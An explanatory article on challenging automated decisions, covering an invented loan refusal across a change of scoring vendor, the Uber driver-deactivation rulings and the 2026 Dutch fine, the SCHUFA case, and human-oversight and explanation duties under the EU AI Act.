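# Contesting AI decisions: human appeal, named owners and decision logs that survive a change of vendor

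## What it takes to challenge an AI decision

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. Courts and ombudsmen have long existed partly to provide it. It now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) governance because lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies rely on software, often machine learning, when they refuse a loan, suspend a worker or deny care. Some laws, including Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), give people a right to contest certain automated decisions. This right is of little use unless the person has a way to exercise it, someone inside the organisation is responsible for the decision, and there is a record to check the decision against.

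*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ordinary ways these decisions go wrong. Developers may train a system on inaccurate or irrelevant data, or write rules that misstate the policy it should apply. The individual's file may contain a mistake, or a member of staff may misread a recommendation. A statistical model gets some cases wrong even when everything works as designed, so some people will always have good grounds to appeal. The paper's recommendations concern US government agencies and apply to any kind of automation, including simple systems without machine learning. Lawfare's summary of the same work, also titled *Challenging the Machine*, extends the advice to private firms.

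### A refused loan

In an invented example, a woman applies to a lender for a loan to replace her car. She is the affected person, the person an organisation makes a decision about. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support that decision. It sends her details to vendor A, the outside company that supplies the scoring model, and gets back a score of 0.71, her estimated probability of repaying. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone below 0.72. A loan officer looks at the score and the threshold and confirms the refusal. In the notice, the lender tells her that her debts are too high for her income and gives an address for appeals.

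She thinks the lender is wrong, because she paid off the largest of those debts in the spring. Getting a letter from her old creditor takes some weeks, and in that time the lender's contract with vendor A ends and it moves to vendor B. Her appeal arrives after the switch.

The reviewer's options in an appeal depend on the decision record, which is everything the lender stored about that decision (the inputs, the output, the system version, the human actions and the reasons). They also depend on whether the scoring system has a named owner, a specific person at the lender who answers for the system and can change or stop its use.

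Mortgage lenders depend heavily on outside systems for automated credit decisions. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications filed from 2019 to 2023 in the six states with the most filings. Two systems handled between 78% and 90% of the automated credit decisions each year, and more than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of theirs through a single provider.

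### Recourse and explanation are something else

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have qualified with a few thousand less in debt. She could pay down what she owes and apply again. This is recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time, and it helps someone who was correctly refused. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish it from contestability because a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as valid, while a person contesting it starts from the presumption that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and relies on the two sides cooperating, while contesting concerns a past one. When someone contests a decision, the organisation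 may prefer that nobody finds the error, because finding it could damage trust or bring liability.

The term "recourse" has no settled meaning. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, count disputing an outcome as a form of recourse. The narrow sense, which covers only what a person can do to get a different outcome next time, is more useful here because advice on how to qualify can be mistaken for a reply to a complaint that nobody has examined.

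A person usually needs an explanation of a decision before she can object to it, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that an explanation gives her only limited help. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank's automated system turns down because of her debt-to-income ratio. The refusal might result from a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. Many explanations are counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. If the bank told Aisha the ratio it required, she could work out that hers already met it and spot the mistake. But many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and nothing ensures that she receives the one that exposes the error. Showing her the figures on file would be simpler and would reveal the error every time.

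Freiesleben and colleagues describe a lender that approves a loan when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *x̃* is the data it holds on the applicant, *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment and *τ* is the threshold. Under its own policy, the lender should approve when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is the true data and *p* is the true probability. Common explanation methods test how the model's output changes when its inputs change. They may reveal something absurd, such as that asking for a bigger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. For three widely used methods, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a finding shows an error somewhere near the applicant's case but does not establish whether the decision in her own case was right. Most models have errors somewhere, so a lender could accept the finding and still refuse her.

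The same paper names three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision by the lender's own standards:

- Wrong data: *x̃* differs from *x*, and the same model gives a different result on the corrected figures. The lender can hardly object without doubting the model it relies on.
- Overruling evidence: a fact the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Here the applicant has to persuade a person, because the model has no place to enter the fact.
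- Predictive multiplicity: equally good models disagree about her. If 30 of 100 such models would have approved the loan, then at least 30 of them are wrong about her whichever answer is right. The disagreement therefore sets a floor on the chance of error, provided that her data are correct and that the lender has no reason to prefer the model it used.

Multiplicity is the hardest of these to use, because a lender that buys one score from one vendor is unlikely to have a hundred models to compare. The applicant with the creditor's letter has the simplest kind of case, which is wrong data, but she needs to know which debt figure went to vendor A. The framework also does not try to settle ethical objections to the lender's norms, such as that the threshold is unfair or the model is discriminatory.

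Evidence from litigation supports the same conclusion, with large reservations. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or settled well in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none did so in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Claimants with evidence succeeded 92% to 94% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing, and claimants failed in all four cases where they had a detailed explanation but no evidence.

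Stewart warns against concluding from these figures that access causes success. Lawyers pick strong cases, and claimants with strong cases tend to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded every case alone. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a mark of a strong case. The four failures are few, but they show that a person can know exactly why an organisation refused her and still have no means of proving it wrong.

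### Oversight, review and appeal

An organisation that promises "a human in the loop" may mean one of several arrangements, some of which are no use to the applicant. Human oversight means that people monitor a system in use and have the power to disregard, override or stop it. At the lender, this could be a risk team that watches approval rates and notices when vendor A's scores suddenly drop, but the team could do its job well without ever opening her file.

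Human review is a person's reconsideration of one individual decision, before or after it takes effect. The loan officer who confirmed the refusal was supposed to review the decision before it took effect. Landau and colleagues show that such review can add very little. If the rule allows loans only to people who score above 580, and an officer sees a score of 580 and refuses, the algorithm has made the decision. This review is nominal, meaning it exists only on paper. A safeguard is operational if it can change outcomes in practice.

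An appeal is the affected person's request for human review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. The creditor's letter is easily enough to trigger a review. To overturn the decision, somebody has to establish that the lender used the old debt figure and that it affected the outcome.

An internal appeal goes to the deployer itself, and an external one to a regulator, tribunal or court. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes using both, with a structurally separate internal unit and an outside body that can hear cases next. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. The internal unit is quick and close to the files, but it belongs to the organisation whose decision is in dispute. A court is independent, but going to court in practice requires a lawyer, and Stewart estimates that obtaining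 documents through a lawsuit takes months to years. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, reports that most of its interviewees were familiar with the judicial routes but not the others. Judicial routes alone are a poor basis for designing appeals, because few people will go to court over a decision such as a car loan.

An escalation route is the set path by which a case, or a pattern of errors, reaches someone with more authority. An appeal fixes only one result. If the reviewer finds that vendor A's debt data was three months late, other applicants were denied loans for the same reason. Most of them have probably not complained, so someone has to report the problem to the named owner.

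### Five questions for any case

Stewart sorts failed challenges by where they break down. The person may get no reasons, get reasons she cannot check, or have evidence but no forum to take it to. The forum may have no standards for deciding, or a successful challenge may lead to no correction. This list covers only one person's dispute. Adding what happens while she waits and what happens to everyone else gives five questions.

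1. Can the affected person find the route and learn the reasons? Landau and colleagues treat notice as a prerequisite: people must learn that an automated process played a part, in enough detail to know what to present in reply. Money, language and time off work matter as well. Moreira and colleagues score systems on practical points such as fee waivers, help with filing and fixed timelines, and Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know which questions to ask.

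2. Does the reviewer have the evidence, time, independence and authority to change the result? Abiri wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the record, which the organisation cannot withdraw. A reviewer with full access and a few minutes per file can still do little except confirm. The reviewer must also be free to weigh facts that the automated process left out.

3. Is the harm paused meanwhile? A refused borrower goes without the car, and there is not much to pause. For a suspended worker or a patient whose treatment has stopped, the wait may do most of the damage even if the appeal succeeds. Abiri asks for short, published deadlines and a rule that silence does not count as a refusal.

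4. Do repeated errors reach someone who can fix the system? Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how many challenges arrive and what they concern, because a high rate may mean that the system needs redesign or removal. A low rate is harder to read, since it may only mean that people did not know how to appeal.

5. Can the organisation produce the record later? *Record Sufficiency* (2026) puts the reason simply: nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. The same paper adds that a good record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

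If the answer to any of these questions is no, the other safeguards may exist in name only. Abiri warns that if appeals never change anything, people learn to see the process as a performance.

### Why a change of vendor tests all five

Even a small update to a model can make it impossible to reproduce or explain an earlier decision using the new version. In an experiment on real credit data, Han found that a routine refresh of a model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it. Han also tested four successive releases of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, on 32 constructed financial cases over 185 days. The second release matched the first on every case. After that, the match fell to 29 of 32, and the third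 and fourth releases differed from the first on different cases. With so few cases, all invented, the rate means little for credit scoring, but a lender using such a model could get different decisions without changing anything itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit result also stops describing the system once the provider replaces the model, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date.

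A move from vendor A to vendor B replaces the whole model. The address in the old notice may lead to a mailbox nobody reads. The reviewer may have lost access to vendor A's case files, and the manager who owned the old system may have moved on when the contract ended. Complaints about vendor A's late data now seem to be about the past, so no one feels obliged to pursue them, although the people refused loans based on that data still don't have them.

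The reviewer can also avoid investigating the refusal by simply running the applicant through vendor B's model. If she passes, she gets her car and the lender closes the appeal. But vendor B's score is no evidence about whether the first refusal was right. The lender has in effect treated her appeal as a new application, and it has learned nothing about the stale debt figure or the other people it affected. If vendor B's model turns her down, she is even worse off, because she has a second refusal and still doesn't know whether the first was right.

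Stewart therefore insists that any test use the model version that made the decision, and Landau and colleagues ask that systems be able to reproduce past decisions. This may be impossible after a change of vendor. According to Han, a lender can keep its own inputs, outputs and reasons without the provider's help, but it cannot keep a model that belongs to someone else. The applicant could prove the data wrong by comparing the lender's copy of the debt figure with her creditor's letter. But that would not show what score vendor A's model would have returned on the right figure, and with a score of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.72, the whole dispute may depend on that. Stewart would count the missing evidence against the organisation, much as courts may draw an adverse inference against a party that fails to preserve evidence.

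## Uber's driver deactivations and the test of real human review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to close the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that employees had reviewed every case first, but for three of the drivers it could not show that this review had been meaningful. The court therefore concluded that software alone had made those three decisions, which brought them under Article 22 of the GDPR.

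### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect, and cutting off a driver's income is a significant one. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice read the right not to be subject to such decisions as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. That matters because many people do not know about the protection. In a survey published in April 2026 by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

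Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to let software decide alone: when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law permits it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law permits the decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

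Article 22 therefore does not apply when a person really makes the decision. If software makes it under one of the exceptions, the affected person can ask for a human to intervene afterwards. This gives organisations a strong reason to say that an employee took part beforehand, since a human decision needs no exception and does not require the Article 22 safeguards.

European data protection authorities have tried to stop organisations from doing this with a token employee. Their guidelines require more than symbolic involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The GDPR itself does not define such involvement, whereas Colorado's rules define what a review must involve.

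### Four drivers and a risk team

Uber's fraud software, called ERAF, applied dozens of rules to drivers' activity to flag possible fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two members of Uber's operational risk team were then supposed to review the case, and internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Uber then sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only Driver 3's message described the alleged behaviour.

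The Amsterdam District Court, which heard the case first, accepted Uber's account that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and that two employees had to agree to a deactivation. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court found on that basis that the human involvement was meaningful. In effect, it took a description of the procedure as proof that employees had followed it. In a parallel case, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) call this the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. Uber thus owed its drivers less than Ola did because it could point to a review team.

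The Court of Appeal found that Uber had breached Article 22 in the cases of drivers 1, 2 and 4 because it had not shown that its human reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided based on the conversation. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

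Much depended on which side had to prove whether human review had taken place. A driver in London cannot prove that an employee in Kraków never opened a file, because only Uber has the records. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the site of a Dutch law professor, cite the ruling next to the question of whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof. Whatever the correct legal term, Uber lost on this issue because it relied on its reviewers but had no record of their work.

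Driver 3 lost because Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible, so Article 22 did not apply. That is a low bar, because an interview does not prove that the interviewer could have kept the account open or that anything the driver said could have made a difference. The court was deciding only whether a human had taken part, not whether the fraud finding was right.

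Summaries of the case disagree about its outcome and case number. WageIndicator concludes that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the reasoning it describes. Turner, BDK Advokati and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* all report that the court rejected Uber's claim of human review, and a later court penalised Uber for not complying with the resulting order. WageIndicator also gives the number as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, which is a companion case about drivers' access to their data. The deactivation case is almost certainly 793, because Metikoš cites paragraph 3.25 of that judgment for the one driver whose request the court refused.

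### Trade secrets and an unpaid explanation

The drivers had also asked Uber how its system had reached the decisions. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Uber refused to give it, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the details. The Court of Appeal held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since Uber could have disclosed some of the information without revealing its secrets. The court wanted drivers to learn which factors had affected the decisions and, in aggregate, how much weight those factors had carried.

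This did not help driver 3, because the court read the right to information about the logic as covering only solely automated decisions, and it had just found that the decision about driver 3 was not solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for information about the logic even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, an organisation that adds a short interview gives people a hearing but may take away their right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap with a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

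The other drivers also had to wait for an explanation after they won. In October 2023, six months after the appeal ruling, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not explained its decisions to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Uber again cited trade secrets and said that a human team had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding the information to serve its business interests, as the drivers' union reports in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

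The EU Court of Justice addressed the same conflict in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the decision. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

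The court also suggested that an explanation might suffice if it showed the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness that Huang and Grote identified, which is that it can be true without revealing the error. Another part of Article 15 helps the refused borrower more, because it entitles her to a copy of the data.

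In April 2026 the AP began consulting on draft guidance about such explanations. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft separates general explanations of how a system decides from specific explanations of individual cases, and one purpose of an explanation in the draft is to check the accuracy of the data.

### The fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, this time for deactivations in which it found no human involvement at all. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022.

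Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, such as needless detours to raise the fare. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension, or a permanent one if they persisted. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

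The AP thus treated a temporary suspension as a significant decision. A suspended driver earns nothing through Uber while waiting for a human to review the file, and the review does not bring back the lost fares. This is true even if the company considers the suspension a precaution and the later review the real decision. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. One reasonable objection is that some suspensions may be urgent, such as when someone appears to have stolen a driver's account. The contract exception in Article 22 can cover such cases, but a company that uses it has to justify doing so and provide the safeguards.

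Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said it had never automated any permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings in 2021.

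The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground. It leaves out all drivers the software temporarily suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the AP has not published its own total. In the Court of Appeal, Uber also claimed that humans reviewed cases before permanent deactivation, but it failed to substantiate this for three of four drivers. Those three cases cannot show what happened in thousands of others, but they are a reason to ask for records before accepting the claim.

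The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the violations have stopped. Uber says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to Biçer (2026) in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. On 8 October 2026, the Board said that Uber had appealed and that no court had yet made a final decision.

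The appeal could take years. Uber is still fighting fines of €10 million from 2023 and €290 million from 2024, according to ABC Color's *Países Bajos multa a Uber con 825 millones por violar los derechos* (2026). PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. The new fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, so a court could also uphold the findings but lower the amount.

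Even if the fine stands, the drivers receive none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action seeking compensation for them. Another collective claim, summarised in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver to offer each ride and sets the pay for it.

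### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

Courts have so far said more about what fails as human review than about what would pass. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the March 2025 draft guidance from the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes a comment that the scarce precedents from the EU Court of Justice and national courts do not make the task easier. The draft drew on those few rulings, on research and on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The final guidance, which the AP published in July 2025, gives the regulator's view of the law and does not bind courts.

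According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, the guidance groups its advice under four headings: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) includes a loan application among its examples, so the invented lender is a fair test.

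**Human factors** concern the reviewer. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The AP's draft also required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to be willing to use it when a case calls for it. The lender's loan officer only compared 0.71 with 0.72. Even an officer with full authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

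**Technology and design** determine what the reviewer can see. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations told the AP that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes nobody can understand. A reviewer can't check the reasoning of such a model, but can still do useful work. The loan officer can notice that a debt figure is three months old without understanding vendor A's model, but only if the screen shows the figure and its date, not just the score.

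**Process** covers when the review happens and what it consists of. Uber's reviewers got involved before the permanent deactivation, early enough to prevent it, but the court saw no sign that they had spoken to drivers 1, 2 and 4. Similarly, the lender's officer confirms refusals before they go out, but the applicant can mention her repaid debt only afterwards. A short call or a request for recent statements, at least in cases close to the threshold, would reveal this kind of error before the refusal went out. It would also take staff time, which lenders presumably bought the score to save.

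**Governance** concerns whether anyone in the organisation knows if the reviews work. Uber had written protocols telling its staff to look beyond the software, but these did not help it in court because it could not show that staff had followed them in the cases before the judges. The lender could record how often its officers depart from the score, and their reasons. A low count could mean that the model is good or that the officers approve whatever it produces. To find out which, the named owner could slip files with known errors into the queue and see how many the officers catch.

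### When the vendor's score is the decision

Uber ran its own fraud software, but the lender buys its scores, which raises the question of which company made the decision. The EU Court of Justice answered that question in the SCHUFA case. A lender in Germany had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

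The court saw that this argument would leave her unable to get an explanation. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

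It did not quantify "strongly", and in many cases the answer will depend on what the lender's staff do with the score. The invented lender's policy is to refuse everyone below 0.72, so vendor A's score of 0.71 clearly decided the application before the officer opened the file. If vendor A calculates scores on its own account, as SCHUFA does, it would need one of the three exceptions and would have to give the applicant an explanation. If it only runs a model on the lender's instructions, the lender has those duties.

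The ruling gives her someone to ask, but she may have to pursue both companies to get the mistake fixed. Vendor A can correct her score, but only the lender can grant the loan, and the lender may not know how the score was produced. She keeps her rights against vendor A after the lender moves to vendor B, though they will be of little use if vendor A has already deleted her data.

Regulators and courts have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. According to PPC Land, an Austrian decision in September 2025 found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. PPC Land also lists a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

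### A proposal to loosen the rule

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026. The new text would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. At present, a person can argue that the contract exception does not apply because an employee could have made the decision, so automating it was not "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even if a human could have made the decision.

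PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's rewrite. This is probably right in one respect, because Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions. It would still have had to tell drivers about them. The rewrite also keeps the safeguards, so a suspended driver could still demand that a person review the case, and Uber would still need someone able to lift the suspension.

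## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the evidence on human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that help to make decisions, rather than to the individual decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others stand alone and are high-risk because organisations use them for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Those purposes include evaluating people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the invented lender's scoring model is high-risk.

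Under the Act, the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, must make human oversight possible, and the deployer must supply the people to do it. In the loan example, vendor A is the provider and the lender is the deployer. This arrangement protects people only if a trained person with the right tools notices when the system is wrong, and the experiments testing whether overseers do so are not very encouraging.

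### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore the last protection against risks that remain after those requirements are met. The paragraph concerns the risks of a system, which an overseer could keep low overall while some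 individuals still received wrong decisions.

**Paragraph 3** requires the safeguards to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, Vendor A might build a screen that shows the date of every debt figure. It might also instruct lenders to have an officer check the source documents whenever a score falls within 0.03 of the threshold. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

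In both forms, the provider decides what oversight the system needs. That makes sense for technical limits, which vendor A knows best, but less sense for working conditions, because vendor A does not know whether the lender's officers have two minutes or twenty to review each file.

**Paragraph 4** lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

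- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

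Stopping an AI system requires more authority than overriding one of its decisions. A loan officer who overrides a score helps one applicant, while stopping the scoring model affects everyone who applies that day, and few lenders would let a junior officer do it. If the officer can't quickly reach someone who is allowed to stop the model, the stop button is useless in practice.

The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five. It requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but does not require evidence that awareness changes what they do. Vendor A could add a warning to its manual and argue that it had complied.

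**Paragraph 5** is the strictest and covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other paragraph of Article 14 requires a human to check every result before anyone acts on it. Article 14 gives a borrower no such check, although the GDPR may give her one. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields can do great harm.

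### The people the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it and keep its logs. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

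"Support" is the least precise of the four words and may be the most important. An officer with a certificate and the formal right to overrule scores may still confirm every one because the queue is long or a manager questions each departure. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and does not specify a workload, a minimum time per case or protection for overseers who disagree with the system.

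Article 26(2) also does not require a single named owner. A lender could assign forty loan officers to oversight and comply with its wording even if none of them answers for the model as a whole. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether any of these people know the model's weaknesses or have ever overruled it.

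The deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A debt figure that is three months out of date may well fail that test if the lender supplied it, but if vendor A fetched the figure itself, the duty does not clearly apply to the lender. A financial institution that complies with the governance rules of EU financial services law is treated as meeting the duty to monitor. Many lenders will therefore monitor their scoring models through existing risk departments, which are used to watching for loan losses and may not notice wrongful refusals, because these cause no loan loss.

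In July 2026 the EU also relaxed the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26(2)'s stricter requirements still apply to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### A complaint and an explanation, but no appeal

Articles 14 and 26(2) impose duties on companies. The affected person has two rights, but neither requires the lender to reconsider its decision.

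Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. It does not have to rule on the complainant's case, and the article gives it no power to grant her a loan. Her complaint could still matter to other people, because if forty applicants report old debt data from vendor A, the authority has a reason to inspect the model. Article 85 is therefore more useful for escalating a pattern of errors than for getting one person a remedy.

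Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

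Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an interview like the one Uber held with driver 3 would not defeat the claim. But the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to an argument published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, its practical effect may therefore be limited because the GDPR's older right takes precedence. Article 86 fills a real but narrow gap by covering decisions that a person formally makes while relying on a high-risk system.

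Consumer groups had campaigned for the article. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording does not quite guarantee this. A lender could arguably comply by telling an applicant, "Your credit score played a decisive role, and the main element was your debt relative to your income." She still would not know which debt figure the lender had used, and would have to ask for her data under the GDPR as well.

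The omission of a right of appeal from the Act was deliberate. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and that the Act's complaint procedure is additional. The claim about existing remedies is partly true for solely automated decisions, because Article 22 of the GDPR provides safeguards. When an officer signs the decision, the person affected depends on what the sector or country offers, which might be a banking ombudsman, a labour court or only an ordinary lawsuit.

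### The dates, and the systems they leave out

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them a few days before that date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
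| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

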